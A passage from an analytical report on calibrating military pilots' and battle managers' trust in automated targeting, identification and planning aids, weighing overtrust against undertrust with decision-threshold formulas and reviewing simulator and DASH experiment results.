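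Patriot was far more accurate than the invented aid, but its crews had far more chances to be wrong. The Board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot units in the millions, so even an error rate of one in a million could lead to a mistaken engagement. Patriot units fired on two friendly aircraft. According to the Board, the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for conditions in Iraq. The threshold formula supports both judgements. In a heavy attack, most tracks labelled as threats are missiles and failing to engage one does great harm, so acting on the label makes sense. When there are few missiles and thousands of friendly flights, operators need other evidence before they fire.

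### What a check is worth

That evidence takes time to collect. Suppose the pilot can interrogate the contact again or ask a controller, and this check catches a wrong label with probability $d$. During the delay, an attacker may fire first or escape. Let $h$ be the probability that the delay turns a right label into a loss as bad as never having fired. Checking beats firing at once when the mistakes it prevents are worth more than the opportunities it wastes:

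$$(1-p)\,d\,C_{\text{false}} > p\,h\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

Take a check that catches 80 per cent of wrong labels and spoils 20 per cent of right ones, with a mistaken attack again costing 20 times as much as a miss. At $p = 0.95$, the left side is 0.80 and the right side 0.19, so the pilot should check. At $p = 0.99$, the left side drops to 0.16 while the right side edges up to 0.198, and the pilot should fire at once. The expected costs of all three choices, with a miss counted as 1, are:

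| Situation | Fire at once | Hold fire | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.95$, the check works | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| $p = 0.99$, the check works | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| $p = 0.95$, the check catches nothing | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| $p = 0.99$, the check catches nothing | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

In close combat, pilots and operators often have no time to complete a check. An unfinished check catches nothing, so $d = 0$, the left side of the inequality is zero, and starting the check only adds delay.

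With a working check, the best choice is to hold fire when $p$ is below about 0.83, check when it is between 0.83 and about 0.988, and fire when it is higher. These two thresholds correspond to Pauker and Kassirer's in medicine, which separate withholding treatment, testing, and treating without a test. Without time for a check, the best choice is to fire only when $p$ is above 0.952. A pilot who would have checked a label with a $p$ of 0.90 should now hold fire, and one who would have checked at 0.97 should now shoot. Time pressure can therefore justify relying more on some labels and less on others, even if the pilot's trust in them hasn't changed.

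Among other things, the model leaves out the chance that a check wrongly clears a real attacker, which would have to count as part of $h$. It also leaves out checks that give a graded answer instead of a yes or no. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating a graded test result as a yes or no with fixed error rates makes testing look less worthwhile than it is. The same may be true of a second look at a radar contact, since a pilot can demand stronger evidence of hostility where most of the traffic is friendly.

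The probability that a contact is hostile may also be linked to the harm from misjudging it. A contact flying fast and straight at a fighter is more likely to be hostile than one flying away, and more dangerous if it is. Unlike a disease, an enemy can also learn where pilots hold fire and fly there deliberately, which would raise the share of attackers among the aircraft that pilots spare.

Finally, someone has to weigh the death of an ally, the loss of an airliner full of passengers and the loss of a jet on a single scale. People who think no military gain could justify a known risk to an airliner will reject that scale, but they can still use the formula to work out how many attackers would get through if they refused to accept the risk.

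### When the alternative is to do the job oneself

An operator who distrusts a machine can sometimes hold fire, but a pilot who does not want software to fly the jet has to fly it, and may do so badly. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, built a test for this situation from three probabilities. $P_{\text{auto}}$ is the machine's chance of success, $P_{\text{man}}$ is the person's chance doing the task manually, and $P_{\text{trust}}$ is the person's estimate of the machine's chance. They write the person's estimate of their own chance, which amounts to self-confidence, as $\hat{P}_{\text{man}}$.

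$$\text{overtrust: } P_{\text{trust}} > \hat{P}_{\text{man}} \ \text{ and } \ P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}}$$

$$\text{undertrust: } P_{\text{trust}} < \hat{P}_{\text{man}} \ \text{ and } \ P_{\text{man}} < P_{\text{auto}}$$

Under Okamura and Yamada's test, people overtrust a machine when they think it is better at the task than they are but it is actually worse, and undertrust it when they make the opposite mistake. This is narrower than the ordinary definition. Suppose a pilot expects the software to win 90 per cent of fights, when it wins 70 per cent and the pilot would win 50. The pilot overestimates the software, but this is not overtrust under the test, because handing over is still the better choice.

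Their test compares success rates, so it treats all failures alike and can give the wrong answer when some failures do more harm than others. For example, a hypothetical pilot who identifies contacts by eye recognises 90 per cent of hostile aircraft and mistakes 2 per cent of others for hostile. Among 1,000 hostile aircraft and 1,000 others, the pilot misses 100 hostile aircraft and mistakes 20 others for hostile, for a success rate of 94 per cent. A hypothetical aid misses 50 and mistakes 50 others for hostile, for a success rate of 95 per cent, so the test favours deferring to the aid. But if a mistaken attack does 20 times as much harm as a miss, the aid's errors do 1,050 units of harm and the pilot's do 500.

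An older method, from Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), avoids this problem by comparing the human's and the machine's miss rates and false-alarm rates separately, then weighting them by how serious each error is and how often the event occurs. Okamura and Yamada recognise that people also use automation for reasons other than success, such as speed or a lighter workload. They suggest multiplying $P_{\text{man}}$ by a coefficient to allow for these reasons, but designers would have to find its value by experiment, and a single coefficient still can't distinguish a miss from a false alarm.

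#### Does choosing the machine show trust?

Nobody can observe $P_{\text{trust}}$ directly, so Okamura and Yamada infer it from choices. A person who hands the task to the machine presumably thinks the machine is better at it. The researchers tested this in an online experiment with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the road image themselves. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and its reliability fell to 50 per cent. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout. Participants who examined the images themselves during the storm were right 86 per cent of the time.

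Participants who got no further warning inspected manually 15 per cent of the time in good weather and 22 per cent in the storm, a difference that could be chance. Another group, when they kept choosing the drone in the storm, got a short message suggesting that this might not be a good choice. Their manual inspections rose from 17 to 63 per cent, and they became better than the group without warnings at telling damaged road from sound road. Their overall accuracy was also higher, at 72 against 60 per cent, but the differences in accuracy across the groups were not statistically significant.

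The experiment is reasonable evidence that people can ignore a visible drop in reliability, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about combat, because participants lost nothing by missing a pothole, and 78 of the 194 people who started steered the drone off the route and did not finish enough inspections to be counted. Automatic inspection was also faster and participants had a time limit, so some may have chosen it to save time.

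Military studies disagree about whether people's use of automation shows how much they trust it. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises Canadian experiments in which ground soldiers' trust in identification aids guided their use of them, though that trust was not necessarily well calibrated. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found that aviators' reported trust was not enough to predict whether they used automation. The kind of task also mattered, and aviators complied more when their workload was higher. Researchers who infer trust from aviators' choices may therefore conclude that they trust automation too much when they are actually overloaded.

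*Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) objects that Okamura and Yamada's method detects misplaced trust only after a series of decisions, so it cannot prevent the first bad one. Each participant in the drone experiment made up to 22 inspections, enough for a pattern to emerge, but a pilot may not survive one mistake.

Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, used the same test as the starting point for a display that would help a pilot judge software flying a dogfight. The display showed an estimate of the software's chance of winning, such as 75 per cent in the next 30 seconds. That estimate was hard to compute, and the software's assessment of the fight changed so often that the display had to slow the changes to a speed people could follow. Even a perfect estimate would give the pilot only $P_{\text{auto}}$, and they would also need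 to know their own chance of winning if they took over at that moment. If the pilot has been looking at another screen, that chance may be much lower than if they had flown the fight from the start.

### How the costlier error changes with the task

No public source gives measured costs for the errors in the table below, so the comparison rests on reasoning about what is at stake.

| Task | Result of overtrust | Result of undertrust | Costlier error |
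|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the ground | The pilot accepts needless recoveries, or flies lower because the system is there | The pilot switches the system off and hits the ground | Usually undertrust |
| Sending an expendable wingman into danger | The drone crashes or an enemy shoots it down | A crewed fighter takes the risk | Usually undertrust |
| Evading a missile | The software turns badly and the missile hits | The pilot takes over, turns badly, and the missile hits | About equal |
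| Identifying aircraft near airliners | The crew shoots down an airliner | A real attacker gets through | Usually overtrust |

Ground collision avoidance has the lowest threshold of the four. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pull-up, a recovery is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash exceeds about 0.1 per cent. By that calculation, 999 needless pull-ups would be justified to save one pilot, but the pilot would have switched the system off long before then, as some did with the real Auto GCAS, and lost its protection. The harm of a needless pull-up therefore includes the added risk of a later crash, which gives designers good reason to keep false alarms rare even though each one does little immediate harm.

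According to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses do, so designers let systems flag more possible errors. Pharmacists' tolerance for false alarms may not extend to pilots, because a pharmacist only has to check a bottle again, while a needless automatic pull-up takes control of the jet from the pilot, perhaps during an attack.

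A pilot can be right to send an expendable drone wingman even when it is more likely to be lost than the crewed fighter. Suppose the fighter and its pilot are worth ten times as much as the drone, and either aircraft would complete the task before coming under fire. If the fighter has a 5 per cent chance of being lost, the drone is the better choice as long as its own chance is below 50 per cent. If success is defined as returning, choosing the riskier drone would count as overtrust under Okamura and Yamada's test. The argument doesn't extend to the drone's weapons, which can kill people whose lives are not expendable.

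Comparing the success rates of the pilot and the software is close to the right way to decide which should fly a missile evasion. Doing nothing is hardly an option, and a failed evasion loses the same jet and crew whoever is flying. The pilot should therefore let the software fly if it is even slightly better. False missile warnings are a separate matter, because acting on one may mean abandoning an attack or turning into a worse position.

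Near airliners, the threshold for firing depends on what the supposed attacker could do. Counting lives alone, suppose that shooting down an airliner by mistake would kill 200 passengers and failing to stop a real attacker would kill a two-person crew. The ratio is 100 to 1 and the threshold is about 0.990. If the attacker could instead sink a ship with 200 people aboard, the threshold falls to 0.50. The lower threshold is not enough reason to trust the label, because an airway is full of airliners and $p$ may be far below even 0.50. In that case, under the formula, the crew should still hold fire or check.

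### Why losses from undertrust go uncounted

The harm from trusting a machine too little is harder to trace than the harm from trusting it too much. When a crew overtrusts a machine and shoots down a friendly aircraft, there is wreckage to examine, and an inquiry records the names of those involved. When a pilot ignores a correct "hostile" label, the enemy may escape. If that enemy kills someone an hour later, the air force will record a combat loss, and investigators may never connect it with the ignored label.

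Counting such losses means working out what would have happened if the person had trusted the machine. Cancro and colleagues compare a Patriot crew's shooting down of a British jet with an example from outside the military. If American judges had followed an algorithm's predictions of which defendants would fail to appear in court, they would have held 41.9 per cent fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. Such an estimate is possible because courts keep records of many similar cases, though nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Air combat provides far fewer cases, and analysts don't have the enemy's records.

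Undertrust can cause accidents. Mehrotra and colleagues mention a train accident in Baltimore as one in which operators did not rely on information from their control systems. In general, undertrust is easiest to see when a crash soon follows a clear warning from the machine. That is much more likely when pilots ignore a ground-collision warning than when operators disregard a hostile classification or leave an autonomous wingman at base.

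Undertrust can also keep pilots from getting the evidence that would correct it. Okamura and Yamada point out that people need new evidence to recalibrate their trust, but may not get any until they change their behaviour. A pilot who has switched a system off sees neither its failures nor its successes. Overtrust has the same problem to a lesser degree, because a pilot who keeps using the system has a chance of seeing it fail.

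Whether a pilot keeps using a system matters more than people's tendency to judge machines harshly for a mistake. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports a meta-analysis in which failures reduced trust about 1.5 times as much as successes built it. If each success adds one point of trust and each failure removes 1.5, trust grows over time as long as the system succeeds more than 60 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, it gains 7.5 points in every ten uses. So harsh judgement alone would not keep a pilot undertrusting a good system they kept using. But a pilot who stops using it after the second failure may never see the successes that would have restored trust.

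An air force could recover some of the missing evidence by letting distrusted software run silently and recording what it would have done. That would work fairly well for identifying aircraft, because investigators could later check the software's labels against what the aircraft turned out to be. It would work less well for dogfighting, because the opponent would have reacted differently to a different manoeuvre.

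### Is overtrust always the worse error?

Okamura and Yamada tested only overtrust, explaining that it "often has more serious adverse effects in actual situations". Their experiment couldn't confirm this, because it did not include undertrust or give the two errors different costs. The threshold model can at least show when the claim would hold. If $t$ is the threshold, the expected loss from making the wrong choice about a label is:

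$$(C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}) \times |p - t|$$

The formula is the same whether the pilot fires when $p$ is below the threshold or holds fire when $p$ is above it, but the limit on the loss differs. The loss is at most $C_{\text{false}}$ for mistakenly firing and at most $C_{\text{miss}}$ for mistakenly holding fire.

If a mistaken attack is 20 times as bad as a miss, and a miss counts as one unit, firing on a label with a $p$ of 0.50 has an expected loss 9.5 units higher than holding fire. Holding fire on a label with a $p$ of 0.99 has an expected loss about 0.8 units higher than firing. Overtrust is much worse for each decision, but undertrust would do more damage in total if pilots wrongly held fire more than 12 times as often as they wrongly fired. Air forces find undertrust the hardest error to count, so they may not know whether it exceeds that ratio. It is therefore defensible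 to say that overtrust is often worse for weapons and identification, but not that it always is. For ground collision, where a miss is the more harmful error, undertrust is usually worse even for a single decision.

Miscalibrated trust can also be harmless. If the threshold is 0.50 and a label's true $p$ is 0.95, a pilot who thinks it is only 0.60 undertrusts the label but still makes the right choice. Tools that monitor trust do not necessarily allow for this. *CRiDiT* (2026), a system for detecting misplaced trust while people use AI, subtracts the machine's estimated trustworthiness from the person's estimated trust and reacts when the gap exceeds a tolerance in either direction. It recommends a smaller tolerance where the risk is higher. In the cockpit, though, using the same tolerance for overtrust and undertrust would often be a poor fit. At a threshold of 0.952, a pilot can overestimate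 a label with a $p$ of 0.96 by any amount and still choose correctly, but underestimating it by one percentage point is enough to make the pilot spare an attacker.

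## Simulator experiments with pilots and battle managers

To tell whether a pilot overtrusts an aid, researchers have to know how reliable the aid is. In a simulator they can set its reliability by choosing which of its answers will be wrong. They can then ask pilots how much they trust the aid and record what the pilots do. This makes simulators the best place to measure calibration, although few experiments with military crews have made full use of this control.

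### Target scores that were sometimes wrong

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 28 people in an F-16 simulator and had them attack enemy air defences with the help of four CCAs. Fourteen were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and the other fourteen had little or no flying experience. On each mission, a tablet in the cockpit listed five possible radar sites, each a real target or a decoy. Software combined the CCAs' sensor readings into a score for each site, from 0 to 100 per cent, and participants were told to treat a score above 80 as a recommendation to attack. They could also open each CCA's readings to check the combined score.

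The experimenters made some of the scores wrong. After a participant attacked a site or dismissed it as a decoy, a message showed what it really was. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet whenever they liked, and the rating box blinked if they ignored it for 45 seconds. Everyone flew four missions of up to 15 minutes, in varying orders. In two missions, some fishing boats turned hostile, and participants had to steer around them as well.

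| Mission | The five scores, in order | Reported trust | Sensible estimate for the fifth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right | Low | 33 per cent |
| 2 | All right | High | 83 per cent |
| 3 | Right, right, right, wrong, wrong | High | 67 per cent |
| 4 | All wrong | Low | 17 per cent |

The last column is a benchmark added for comparison. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a handful of observations:

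$$\text{chance that the next score is right} = \frac{\text{right so far} + 1}{\text{seen so far} + 2}$$

On a five-point scale, mean trust was 3.82 in missions 2 and 3, where the scores were good or at least started well, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4. Trust in mission 3 did not differ significantly from trust in mission 2, even though two of its five scores were wrong. Trust in mission 1 also did not differ significantly from trust in mission 4, even though two of its scores were right. Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first recommendations anchored people's trust and that later changes in accuracy did not shift it significantly.

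If they are right, the participants were poorly calibrated. By the end of mission 1 they were distrusting scores that had become right, and by the end of mission 3 the same people were trusting scores that had become wrong, even though a message after every decision gave the correct answer. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had low resolution in time. The pothole inspectors in Okamura and Yamada's study were similarly slow to stop trusting a drone whose reliability had dropped.

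The participants can be partly excused because they had very little time to learn. In mission 3 the fourth score was the first wrong one, and they learned this only after acting on it, with one site left to judge. Laplace's rule would still have given the fifth score a 67 per cent chance of being right. They could have done much better only by checking the individual CCAs' readings.

The evidence for anchoring is also weaker than it looks. The first three scores in a mission make up most of its scores, so a mission's average trust rating can't separate the effect of early accuracy from the effect of overall accuracy. Suppose a participant tracked accuracy perfectly, rating trust at 4 whenever the scores were right and 2 whenever they were wrong. With evenly spaced ratings, their average would be 3.6 across missions 2 and 3, and 2.4 across missions 1 and 4, which is close to what Scielzo and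 Lin found. The lack of a significant difference within each pair of missions is better evidence, but a study with 28 participants could easily miss a moderate difference. Comparing each person's ratings just before and just after the accuracy changed would test anchoring more directly.

Scielzo and Lin also describe the missions inconsistently. Their text gives the order shown above, while their summary of the design has all five scores wrong in mission 3 and the first two right in mission 4. The text is more likely to be correct, because under the other version participants would have highly trusted a system that was wrong every time.

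#### Did trust improve performance?

Participants followed the recommendations more often, and identified more sites correctly, in missions where they reported high trust. Trust scores from a longer questionnaire after each mission correlated with correct identification (0.41) and compliance (0.48). The running trust score on the tablet did not correlate significantly with either, though Scielzo and Lin treat both trust measures as related to performance in their discussion. They write that higher trust led to higher performance when the recommendations were good.

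The accuracy of the scores would produce such a correlation even if trust had no effect on performance. Anyone who follows accurate scores identifies the sites correctly, gets a message confirming it, and reports more trust, while the same person makes mistakes and reports less trust when the scores are wrong. Pooling the missions then links high trust with good performance. Isolating the effect of trust would require comparing people who saw the same scores. In mission 4, where every score was wrong, the most trusting participants should have done worst. The correlations also treat about 80 missions as independent observations, although only 28 people flew them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

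The pilots started out more willing to trust technology in general than the novices, scoring 3.96 against 3.58 on a five-point questionnaire. They were also 17 years older on average, so the difference may come from age, flying experience or something else about who becomes a pilot.

Both authors work for CAE USA, a simulation and training company, which also paid for the study. They recommend their own trust score to other designers, so an independent test of it would be useful. The company has less of a stake in the finding that people judged the scores badly, though it sells training and so gains if pilots turn out to need it.

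### Measuring trust without asking

Pilots in combat will not stop to rate their trust on a tablet, so researchers would like to infer it from signals pilots give off anyway. Scielzo and Lin tried a wrist sensor, but the simulator's metal shell blocked much of its signal, leaving only heart rate. Heart rate around the messages about results showed a statistically significant difference from heart rate at other times, but the difference was only about 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, against a typical spread of 0.28. With thousands of heartbeats, a difference that small can be significant and still be useless for telling how much a particular pilot trusts the system at a given moment.

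DARPA funded a more ambitious attempt as part of ACE, its programme for software-flown dogfights. In the first phase, the company SoarTech modelled pilots' trust from physiological data and their interactions with the system. It also tested a display that told pilots how trustworthy the dogfighting software was, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021). The plan was to compare each pilot's trust with the software's trustworthiness and correct the pilot's trust when the two did not match. The published account gives no figures for how well the measures or the display worked, and describes the comparison with the software's real capability as the next step. The first phase is therefore evidence that researchers can build a model of trust, but not yet that the model can detect overtrust.

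Later ACE work recorded pilots' eye movements in real aircraft. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) also treats attention as something to calibrate, because pilots must divide it between watching the autopilot and their other tasks.

With all of these signals, overload can look like trust. To separate the two, an experiment has to vary workload and the software's reliability independently, and check that the measure changes only with reliability. Some behaviour is easier to interpret. In DARPA tests several years ago, at least one pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

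### Whether one faulty drone lowers trust in the others

Scielzo and Lin's participants had a single combined score to trust or distrust. A pilot commanding several CCAs may also need to judge each one separately. In a 2009 laboratory experiment, Keller and Rice found that people who saw one unreliable aid make errors also lost trust in reliable aids beside it. Researchers call this the contagion or pull-down effect. In the air, a pilot affected by it would undertrust the good drones and leave them idle because of a bad one.

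Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues looked for the contagion effect of trust in 13 experienced fighter pilots, using a realistic cockpit simulator. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the results, and *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides by project members Mator and Piper, describes the procedure. Each pilot flew six trials with four collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). In four trials, one CCA fell behind in the formation and then corrected itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the fault before an air battle manager, an officer who directs aircraft from a control post, pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each trial, the pilot chose one CCA to strike a valuable ground target, then rated trust and workload for each aircraft.

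Every pilot therefore judged 24 CCAs. Four were faulty, 12 were sound but flew beside a faulty one, and eight flew in trials with no faults. If distrust spread, the 12 should have received lower ratings than the eight, but Lyons and his colleagues found no significant drop. The pilots found the faulty CCAs more mentally demanding, and those who trusted a CCA more tended to report less workload. The researchers had also labelled the CCAs as two types, SNAKE and LION, in case that made it easier for pilots to separate good aircraft from bad. Mixing the types made no detectable difference, but Lyons thought the scenario may not have given the pilots enough reason to care about the types.

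A sample of 13 pilots can rule out only a large effect. A simple comparison of two averages for each pilot has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large, and a little under a 40 per cent chance of detecting a medium effect of 0.5 standard deviations. An analysis using all 24 ratings from each pilot might detect effects somewhat better. Lyons stressed that the sample was small and that other researchers need to repeat the work.

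The fault was also mild, since a drone that lags and catches up again gives a pilot much less reason for general alarm than one that turns towards a friendly aircraft. The result therefore does not show that fighter pilots are immune to a bias that affects people in laboratories.

Whether a pilot should judge each CCA separately depends on why one of them failed. If a CCA lags because its own engine is damaged, the pilot should go on trusting the other three. But if it lags because of a software error and all four run the same software, the others may have the same fault, and a pilot who trusts them as much as before is overtrusting them. Different types of CCA may also run the same software, so a pilot may need to know what hardware and software two aircraft share before deciding whether one's mistake is a reason to trust the other less.

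### Teaching crews to check a drone's proposals

Doubting a CCA is useful only if the crew can tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues at the French air force academy's research centre tested whether a short course could improve that skill (*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, 2026). Their 40 participants were military aircrew with an average age of about 24.

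Each participant flew a low-altitude route in virtual reality for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, a cockpit display showed a target and a reference object, along with a sentence describing their relative positions. The sentence represented a proposal from an uncrewed aircraft and was wrong half the time. The participant had ten seconds to judge whether it was correct while continuing to fly.

After the first flight, 18 participants spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer making 160 more judgements of the same kind. After each one they saw whether they had been right, along with a compass to help them understand the geometry. The other 22 were free to leave. Everyone flew again 24 hours later.

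| Group | Errors before | Errors after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 48 per cent | 25 per cent | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Untrained | 51 per cent | 43 per cent | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

On the first flight, these crews took most of the available time and did no better than guessing, which would have produced 50 per cent errors. After training, they were wrong about a quarter of the time and answered faster. Their accuracy improved significantly more than the untrained group's (p = 0.009), but perceived workload fell by similar amounts in both groups. Because the untrained group did nothing between flights, the experiment can't show whether the feedback helped or whether 160 extra attempts would have been enough without it. This hardly matters to an air force deciding whether to run the course, since the course includes both.

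Hurault and colleagues did not measure trust, but their error rates help to show when a crew should rely on a CCA without checking. Suppose a CCA makes 2,000 proposals and 95 per cent are right, so that 1,900 are good and 100 are bad. Suppose also that crews make the same share of errors on good and bad proposals. A trained crew with a 25 per cent error rate catches 75 of the bad proposals and throws away 475 good ones. Rejecting whatever the crew judges wrong beats approving everything only if:

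$$75\,C_{\text{false}} > 475\,C_{\text{miss}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}} > 6.3$$

A crew that guesses will reject 50 bad proposals and 950 good ones, so its checks are worthwhile only if a mistaken attack is more than 19 times as bad as a missed one. On these assumptions, 45 minutes of training lowers this threshold to about 6.

The real figure could well be higher. Crews in the experiment had good reason to be suspicious, since half the proposals they saw were wrong. If only one in 20 were bad, crews might come to expect good proposals and catch fewer of the bad ones.

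### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Battle managers face the same problem with many more proposals. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers from several companies, along with an Air Force team, watched battle managers work in simulated battles in Las Vegas and, in about two weeks or less, wrote tools to help them. Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, reported most of the results.

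| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide what actions are possible against, or for, something on the battlefield | Average decision time fell seven-fold with the tools | Three times as many valid solutions; machine errors about equal to human errors |
| DASH 2, summer | Match a weapon to a target | Under 10 seconds, against about 16 minutes | Accuracy about equal to humans |
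| DASH 3, September | Build a full course of action around the attack | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes | 97 per cent valid for the best tool, 48 per cent for humans |

In DASH 1, crews fought a scenario without the new tools and then similar ones with them, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Because the tools always came second, practice could explain some of the sevenfold increase in speed, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

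Reported speed figures for DASH 2 vary. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while crews took 16 minutes to produce three. By those figures, the software was about 120 times faster at producing a set of plans and about 400 times faster per plan, which probably explains the 400-fold advantage reported by Breaking Defense.

The quality of the plans was less impressive. Claude said they "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a target in cloudy weather. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. This suggests that developers can fix such software quickly, but roughly three in ten of that tool's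 recommendations were invalid in the experiment as run.

Henley also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 20 seconds per solution, a person would need over 33 hours to check one company's output. In practice, a battle manager would look at the top few solutions to each problem, and so would be trusting the software's ranking as well as its plans.

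#### The 97 per cent

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports the most striking result, from DASH 3, where the best tool's plans were valid 97 per cent of the time and the humans' plans 48 per cent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The problems were deliberately outside the crews' normal training, and one participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Crews had to remember about 20 pages of new material and used unclassified stand-ins for the systems and data they knew. The best tool's developers, however, had reformatted all the data and translated the written briefings so that their software could use them. Ohlund also said that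 none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against human crews in general. Choosing the top scorer after seeing the results overstates its validity. Suppose six tools each had a true validity of 85 per cent, and evaluators scored 20 plans from each. The highest of the six scores would average about 94 per cent through luck alone. The overstatement shrinks as evaluators score more plans, but Henley does not give the number of plans or the other tools' scores.

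The meaning of "valid" is also unclear. In DASH 1 the software had to respect constraints such as the rules of engagement and the time available, so a valid answer presumably met them. For DASH 3, Henley does not explain who judged the plans, by what standard, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. An evaluator who is impressed by a tool may judge its plans more leniently. Staff also introduced the weather by hand, as airfield closures or delays, so the 97 per cent may not cover the kind of mistake Claude had described, involving a weapon that can't see through cloud.

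Software that can remember every range and probability in a long briefing still has an advantage over a tired person with an hour to plan, and a gap of 49 percentage points is hard to attribute entirely to the set-up. But the result only shows how well the software plans, and calibration also depends on whether crews can tell when its plans are invalid. Crews whose own plans were valid less than half the time might struggle to recognise the software's few invalid ones, although finding a flaw is often easier than writing a plan. Henley gives no figure for how often crews caught an invalid plan.

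The evidence on trust is anecdotal. Henley reports that operators began as sceptics and that their trust rose steadily. One of them, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point. That sounds like reasonable calibration to a tool whose plans need finishing. Whether the general rise in trust was justified depends on which tool each person was using. A battle manager who applied the 97 per cent figure for one tool to another would probably be overtrusting the second.

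#### Three tools in a row

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for the three tasks into one sequence, with a different company's software at each step. One officer said a single task used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tools they could do five or six in that time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that analysis was still under way and that Ohlund was describing only initial trends.

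Errors add up along such a sequence. If each tool is valid 90 per cent of the time, the errors are independent and a good plan needs all three steps to be right, then the final plan is valid only 73 per cent of the time:

$$0.90^3 \approx 0.73, \qquad 0.97^3 \approx 0.91$$

The operators may also find it difficult to tell which tool is to blame. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that they saw the same interface whichever company's software ran behind it. This makes the system easier to learn, but it could remove the cue that Lyons's fighter pilots had when they could see which CCA had fallen behind. A battle manager who sees a bad plan may have to distrust the whole sequence, including two tools that worked correctly.

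### What simulators leave out

Machines in these experiments fail much more often than any air force would accept. About half of Scielzo and Lin's scores were wrong, as were half the French proposals, and one in six of the CCAs that Lyons's pilots judged was faulty. Experimenters have little choice. If an aid failed once in 1,000 decisions, Scielzo and Lin's 28 participants, who judged at most 560 sites between them, would probably never have seen a failure:

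$$0.999^{560} \approx 0.57$$

Frequent faults keep pilots checking the automation, so these experiments probably understate automation bias. Researchers could plant one failure in a long series of otherwise faultless sessions, but they would get only one useful observation from each pilot, and fighter pilots' time is expensive.

The simulated enemies were also fairly passive; Scielzo and Lin's decoys, for example, did not adapt to the pilot. A real opponent who learned that pilots attack anything scoring above 80 would try to build decoys that score higher than that. If first impressions anchor trust, the opponent could also let the first few scores be right and begin the deception later. The DASH organisers have begun to address this problem. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that a later round went beyond "simple, reactive scenarios"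 to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, and that the experimenters were using game theory. Henley reports no error rates for that round.

Mistakes in a simulator also kill nobody. A participant who attacked a decoy got a message about it and carried on. The experiments can therefore help measure how reliable people think a label is, but they provide very little evidence of how sure those people would want to be before firing near a real airliner. In the threshold formula, they inform the pilot's estimate of $p$ but reveal almost nothing about $C_{\text{false}}$.

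Fear may be the hardest part of combat to reproduce in a simulator. Ohlund wanted the DASH 3 crews to feel stressed, and gave them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems. A deadline imitates the shortage of time in combat, but not the physical danger. It isn't obvious whether real danger would make pilots rely on software more or less. A frightened pilot might take over from software that was flying well, or might leave bad software in charge because they could no longer think clearly enough to take over. The French crews also sat in a fixed seat throughout, so they couldn't feel the software's turns as they would in a real jet.

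## Experiments and tests in real aircraft

In a real jet, the pilot feels every turn the software makes, and a bad enough turn can kill everyone aboard. Test teams therefore put a safety pilot on board, plan the manoeuvres in advance and usually arrange for the opponent to cooperate. These precautions make live tests possible, but they remove some of the dangers that would make trust difficult in combat.

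### Measuring trust during a dogfight

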